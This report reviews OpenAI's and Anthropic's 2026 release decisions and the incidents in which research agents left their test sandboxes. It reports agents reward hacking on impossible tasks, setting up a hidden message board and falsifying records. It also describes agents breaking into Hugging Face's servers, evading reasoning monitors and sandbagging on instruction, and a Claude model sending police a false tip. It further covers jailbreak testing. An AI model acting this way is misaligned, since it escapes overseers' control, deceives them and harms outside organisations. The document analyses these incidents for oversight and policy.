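| Who advises | A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback |
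| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's advisory group reviews the safeguards and, according to the company, may recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group.

Anthropic's process is less closely tied to individual releases. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on some that only its staff use. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment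 is adequate and whether to go ahead.

If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company. This is a sensible precaution, because a new model can easily look harmless when compared with rivals' models.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic commits to delaying a model only if the model crosses its threshold for automated research and either Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that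 Anthropic hasn't yet matched. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated the doubt itself as a reason for stricter controls on Astra. Anthropic did much the same with one of the thresholds for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, concedes that it is hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic applied its filters for such requests anyway.

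Anthropic was less cautious about automated research. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It continued monitoring but added no new restriction. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, which is closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out the research threshold then in force, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

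### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for harmful behaviour before giving staff wide access on 24 February 2026. In later tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and built working attacks on them without help. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes Anthropic's research in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The company's previous best model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

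On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two main reasons. The model could find flaws for attackers as well as for defenders, and other developers, perhaps less careful ones, would soon have similar models. Defenders therefore needed to start at once. Project Glasswing gave access to twelve named organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

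Anthropic didn't base the decision on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low. The decision can count in the company's favour, since it gave up sales that its own rules allowed. But the policy didn't cover the danger that mattered most in April, and it would not have stopped Anthropic from making the opposite decision.

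Anthropic made wider access conditional on progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try and refine new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, an upcoming version of Claude Opus. It did not set a date for wider access or specify what test result would be good enough.

On 2 June Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which all had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Mythos Preview stayed restricted until the company offered its users a successor on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement.

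Some of the evidence for the restriction came from outside Anthropic. Willison looked up one of the flaws the company had described, in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a recent repair to code that was about 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had noticed that bug reports made with AI had gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Willison still remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, and other critics dismissed the announcement as hype. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 out of a general worry about what it might do and which turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had a list of working attacks.

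The remaining risks Anthropic described were mostly about the model's own behaviour. Its models had rarely taken clearly disallowed actions, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them. Late in its evaluation, the company also found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Restricting access to 50 careful organisations reduces misuse, but it solves neither of these problems.

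### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

The public version relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

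Anthropic concluded from several tests that it could release Fable 5. Outside testers, whom it paid for successful attacks, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. A partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

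On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop". A week later it described its safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic most likely settled for cruder safeguards than it had hoped for. It had said on 2 June that the main difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and the ones on Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. They blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. Outsiders can't check this explanation because Anthropic never published the standard its safeguards had to meet.

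Anthropic has kept separate guarded and restricted versions, apart from an interruption in June, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to both. On 6 October it opened the restricted models to more security professionals, who have to qualify for one of three levels of access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, keep the same division. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, but eight months after the first announcement Anthropic still limits who can use the models' full hacking ability.

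### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it was unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It restricted the model because of this uncertainty. Paused internal work had to meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and the protection of the weights before it could resume. The company also extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

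OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led assessments, it found more unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

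Confirming that the model was this dangerous did not lengthen the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. This is consistent with the framework. But OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The wait ended because of evidence about the safeguards and the model's behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

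These results are encouraging, but on 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explaining that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. There are also signs that the model can sometimes recognise a test, so it may avoid a trap only because it has detected one.

According to OpenAI, the main remaining risk concerns monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and automatic monitors read this text for signs of trouble. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It succeeded when testers told it to underperform on purpose without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these cases.

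Still, the release depended on monitoring as one of its safeguards, and OpenAI was releasing its most dangerous model just as monitoring was getting weaker. The framework offers little help with this problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the 2025 version lists deliberate underperformance and the bypassing of safety mechanisms among its "Research Categories", which cover threats that are poorly understood or that don't yet have good tests.

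### What a 91.5% refusal rate leaves open

OpenAI also tested how Astra responds to jailbreaks aimed at getting forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

For an attacker who can keep trying, 8.5% is a lot. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 36% after five attempts and 83% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, because twenty versions of a bad trick may all fail, while a trick that works once may work again for anyone who learns it. The average refusal rate doesn't show which of these is happening. OpenAI also runs a more demanding test, in which an attacker adapts over many turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

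The comparison with Sol probably makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts with automated attackers tasked with defeating earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is a useful check on whether the model had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. A human expert with a new idea might still do better than either kind of attacker.

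The system card's jailbreak tests, however, leave out the filters and account checks that surround the model in public use. If the 91.5% comes from the same kind of test, the rate for the whole system should be higher. Suppose the other layers stop nine out of ten of the requests that get past the model. The success rate per attempt then falls to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts falls to about 16%. This again assumes independence, but a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

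The figure also gives every success equal weight, whether the model explained something from a textbook or helped attack a hospital. It covers only misuse, so it leaves out cases where an agent breaks into another company's systems while doing an ordinary task that it had no reason to refuse.

### Companies as judges of their own models

The obvious precautionary objection is that, in each of the three decisions, the company that would profit from a release also decided when the safeguards were good enough. The standards leave the company plenty of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to reach, and Anthropic's policy mostly requires strong arguments.

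Outside checks are limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that outsiders would need. It also commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Governments and outside experts tested some of these models before release, but neither framework gives them the power to block a release.

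The developers can reply that nobody else currently knows enough to decide. They have also published a good deal that counts against them, including OpenAI's findings on monitoring and Anthropic's late discovery of gaps in its testing. Both restricted a model before any law required it. This is a fair defence of their honesty, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, which would matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is about to release something similar. Anthropic says much the same in its policy, where it suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

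The other half of the objection is that four weeks, or even nine, seems very little time to establish that a model at the Critical level is safe to give to the public. The developers have a better answer to this half. During the nine weeks of restricted access, Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws and Anthropic built safeguards it hadn't had in April. The benefit of waiting longer would also have shrunk over time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards, and defenders without access would then have faced them unprepared. In all three cases, the most dangerous functions stayed restricted after the public release.

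Even so, at least one of the delays was probably too short. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the UK institute had tested it only briefly and was already making progress towards a universal jailbreak. A few more weeks of testing would have had a good chance of revealing something important, which is when waiting is worthwhile. Little would have been lost, since the Glasswing partners already had access to a comparable model. Anthropic could answer that it can repair a hosted system after release, but this works only if it finds the jailbreak before attackers have used it much.

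Developers could answer much of the objection by announcing, when they restrict a model, which results would end the restriction and who outside the company will check them. OpenAI's definition of Critical already gives similar criteria for starting a restriction, but neither company has published anything as specific about when one may end.

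## The incidents of 2026 and what developers changed afterwards

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted three days, but the behaviour behind it had begun two months earlier. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this behaviour three times before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

### From a stray note to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to ordinary training. In May the company was training several research models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what their code can reach. Many had no internet access, but agents could install software from a shared internal service.

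On 8 May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside that account, one agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, and in a failed attempt to reach the internet it happened to leave a file on the shared service. On 12 May another agent, which needed a different missing file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

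By 26 May, agents had found a way through the service to the internet. At about the same time, an internal team saw both the messages and the unapproved internet access. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated task also created material on Hugging Face, using access tokens that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no link between this and the later break-in.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the shared service while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

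The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked out the service late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it had found. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet.

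On 10 July an agent found more exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get steadily deeper into the company's network. They ran code on 41 production servers, obtained further credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other online services.

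Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had driven "end to end". Nobody had yet connected the intrusion with OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

Meanwhile, other agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, and staff stopped the test runs in response to a security alert that day. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July.

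The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. But the staff on call had identified it more than a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The monitoring tool had worked, and the company still let the run continue. In July, OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in the service. It closed the routes the agents had used but did not change the models, the test or the incentive to cheat.

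### Why the agents did it

OpenAI puts much of the blame on "reward hacking", earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced the trick. OpenAI later found that complex cheating of this kind had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Unauthorised exchanges between agents had also become more serious. The company thinks the agents learned to contact one another from training that rewarded them for working together using an approved tool.

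The agents' persistence made the cheating worse. They rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

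OpenAI had also left most of its safeguards off. It ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. It also wasn't using the system that reviews risky actions or the monitors that read a model's reasoning on these tests. In early experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat flattering, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident. It also doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

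Three outside investigators agree with much of this explanation but disagree about the motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI.

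They agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. They estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. They also report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the behaviour.

OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a general way to work out the "flag", the piece of text that proves an attack has succeeded. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check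 this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of fooling the check they expected. In its August account, OpenAI accepts this but still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver.

Removing the impossible tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible, would have been more likely to prevent the agents from attacking Hugging Face than keeping the answers off the internet, which would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

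The outside report's figures also suggest that the refusals OpenAI cited were exceptions. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. The attack slowed partly by chance, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI's security team did not detect anything for another week.

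Wijk and colleagues describe the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator control, on 26 June. In it, the agent discovers that agents on different tasks already had a bulletin board and were helping one another. Anyone reading that transcript would have had a fairly clear warning 15 days before the breach.

The investigation did not cover the events in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so OpenAI's own statement is the only support for the claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time. The three researchers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, some of which ran to millions of tokens. They did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

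### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, saying it showed that capable agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. This was a franker description than might be expected from a company after an embarrassing break-in, but it also draws attention to the power of the models and away from the staff who let the run continue. Some critics see the incident as ordinary negligence.

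The company made most of its changes to internal use, where the incident had happened. It also tightened release, for partly different reasons.

| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release; largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Parts of Astra's release delayed; public launch on 3 September |
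| Monitoring | Required when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and for all use of Astra with tools | Similar monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions |
| Stopping | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Monitors halt suspicious tasks; in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues |
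| Access | Stronger sandboxes and fewer routes to the internet | Most advanced hacking functions limited to a group of testers |
| Models in the incident | Main research model shut down and its weights locked away | GPT-5.6 Sol still available to the public in August |

OpenAI paused only part of its work. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold. As of 1 September, some small experimental runs were still on hold.

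OpenAI slowed down partly because of the incident and partly because of its early doubts about Astra. Astra's results would probably have brought some of the same measures anyway, especially those affecting its release. The incident gave OpenAI less reason to delay a launch, because the company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented what happened. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI stresses, but the technical report shows that another model from the same family regained administrator control of the shared service on 19 July and went on to take over the research cluster.

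The 30-minute rule responds most directly to what went wrong in June. The staff on call had to decide whether the run was dangerous enough to stop, and they let it continue. The new rule would have required them to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false, and the alert was real. The rule still depends on people following it. OpenAI is working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responds and, eventually, fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

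Too many false alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose OpenAI monitors 10,000 runs a day and one in a thousand wrongly triggers the most serious kind of alert. Staff would have to clear or pause ten harmless runs every day, and would have a strong incentive to clear them quickly.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and the two reports don't quite agree on whether the records were accurate. OpenAI found no case in which the agents' tampering affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained passages where an agent had falsified the record of its actions. Both findings could be true if the monitors read different logs. The falsified passages that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents left visible traces when setting up the falsification. Still, an agent that can alter the record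 even slightly is a problem for a company that is making monitoring its main protection.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is adding scoring that rewards an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes address the causes that both reports identified, whereas better sandboxes mainly limit the damage. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

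The response at Hugging Face shows how safeguards on public models could hinder defenders. An investigator has to study real attack code, and a filter can easily mistake this for preparing an attack. An attacker running a model without safeguards does not face this problem. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme for defenders only after the attack. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI, which is nearly the opposite of keeping powerful models secret.

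### Claude on the open web

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar but smaller failures, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that a configuration error connected them to the real internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

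In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

The mistaken instructions explain only part of what Claude did. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it recognised that real harm was now more likely. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models worked alone, did not try to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task.

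In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

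By the end of August, Anthropic had paused some training and moved teams onto security work. The teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their usual jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new detector that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The detector blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

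Anthropic made a further disclosure on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

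The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

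The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, so the harm was slight. But most of the protections developers had been building would not have caught this case. The model needed no hacking skill, so no capability threshold for cybersecurity applied. It also had permission to use the web, so a detector for escapes or unexpected internet access would have found nothing.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. This precaution is broad for incidents with so little effect, but it is probably sensible, because Anthropic could not yet count on noticing a worse incident. It makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic, and some problems may now appear only after customers start using a model. It also doesn't cover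 internal use outside evaluations, where some of the behaviour in the October disclosure occurred.

### How fast, how costly and how lasting

Both companies were slow to understand that something serious had happened, but acted quickly once they did. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting in late May to connect its agents with a break-in at another company, and told the public a day later. The full technical report took another five weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives pressed for details in the meantime. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. The false tip became public after 83 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them about it.

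Neither company noticed its own incidents promptly, which weakens the argument that a developer can learn safely from small ones. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts was thorough, but it could only find incidents that had already happened. A detector that interrupts a harmful action as it happens does more for safety than a search months later, as long as the detector recognises the action.

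The incidents made OpenAI and Anthropic slow down and spend more on safety, but neither changed direction. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a fixed amount of computing power does about 17% less work when monitored. The company also reports great cost and delay to its most advanced research. Even so, it restarted its largest training run 39 days after linking its agents to the break-in, and released Astra six days after that. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 one month after suspending internet access in its evaluations. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wanted the companies to act sooner: "Next time let's do it proactively".

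Some of the changes should last longer than others. Pauses are meant to be temporary. Better sandboxes need upkeep, but a company has little reason to remove them once it has built them. Monitoring and the 30-minute rule seem more likely to be weakened, because they use computing power and staff time every day, and OpenAI can relax them without anyone's permission if a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic tied the return of internet access to evidence about its monitoring instead of to a date. That is the better approach, but Anthropic is the only judge of that evidence.

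Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios also lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, and doubts whether market pressure will allow such restraint to continue.

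Outside investigators could check whether the changes last, but they would need more access than OpenAI gave in August. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

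## Whether a warning shot would bring restraint

The incidents of 2026 slowed OpenAI and Anthropic for a few weeks. Many people who worry about AI expect a worse incident to push governments to impose limits that no company will accept alone. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how governments react to oil spills, plane crashes and nuclear accidents, and their findings give this hope some support. Disasters sometimes change the law, but mostly when somebody has prepared the change beforehand.

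### Policy windows and focusing events

The standard account of how issues get onto the policy agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for a 1984 book. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Kingdon's three "streams": problems officials recognise, worked-out proposals, and politics, including elections, lobbying and the public mood. The streams run separately most of the time. An issue gets a serious hearing when all three come together, in a short period Kingdon called a policy window. For AI, the problem might be an agent that shut down a hospital, the proposal a draft law on testing agents, and the politics an election in which voters are angry about the shutdown.

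A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem, and it can open a policy window. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, counts an event as potentially focusing if it is rare, does harm or hints at greater harm to come, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Concentrated harm attracts more attention than scattered harm, so an air crash affects the agenda more than a larger number of road deaths. Two events close together also have more effect than one, because people begin to see a trend.

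There is good evidence that these events attract attention. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Getting a new law passed is harder. According to Signé, Birkland's work shows that the same event can have different effects depending on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes were, and whether organised groups were ready to press for a response.

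Prepared proposals win largely because the opportunity to act passes before anyone can write a new one. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began more than a year later and reported in 2004, so Congress chose its response well before it had the commission's findings. School shootings in the United States follow a similar pattern. People blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding, but Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the power and the votes to enact.

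The proposal that is ready when a warning shot comes might not restrain anybody. Signé reviews research on large technology companies, which can define the problem, offer their own products as the answer and lobby for them. After an AI disaster, a company selling AI-powered defences may be better prepared than a campaigner with a draft licensing law. Public concern also seems to influence politicians more on some subjects than on others. In a 2024 study that Signé discusses, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress on economics but not on ethics.

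### What past disasters changed

Thalidomide is probably the best case for the hopeful view. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects and other injuries in roughly 10,000 babies before Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

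Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but by the summer of 1962 opponents had badly weakened his reform bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal. Congress then strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. It also ended the rule under which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. A near miss for the United States had thus led to a law that moved the burden of proof much as the strong precautionary principle would.

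The 1962 drug law was an odd response to the thalidomide disaster. It required proof that drugs were effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. The drug was unsafe, and American law had required evidence of safety since 1938. Congress required proof of effectiveness because Senator Kefauver already had it in his bill. It left out most of what he had wanted on drug prices, his original concern.

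Three Mile Island is a weaker example of a warning shot bringing restraint than people often assume. Part of the fuel in a reactor at this Pennsylvania power station melted on 28 March 1979. Birkland cites research showing that the closed circle of officials who promoted the US nuclear industry had collapsed by 1974, and that the civilian programme was by then dead for practical purposes, though many Americans believe the accident ended the industry's growth. The accident did lead to better safety practices, including a new body through which the companies inspected one another's plants, but it mostly reinforced an existing trend.

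The nuclear industry also used the accident to reassure people. By all accounts it killed nobody, and nuclear companies told Congress that their layers of safety equipment had worked. Oil companies couldn't make that argument after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, because television showed birds and beaches covered in it. Birkland found that oil companies became less willing to appear before Congress, while environmental groups appeared more often. A developer that stops an escaping AI agent just in time could argue, as the nuclear companies did, that its safeguards worked.

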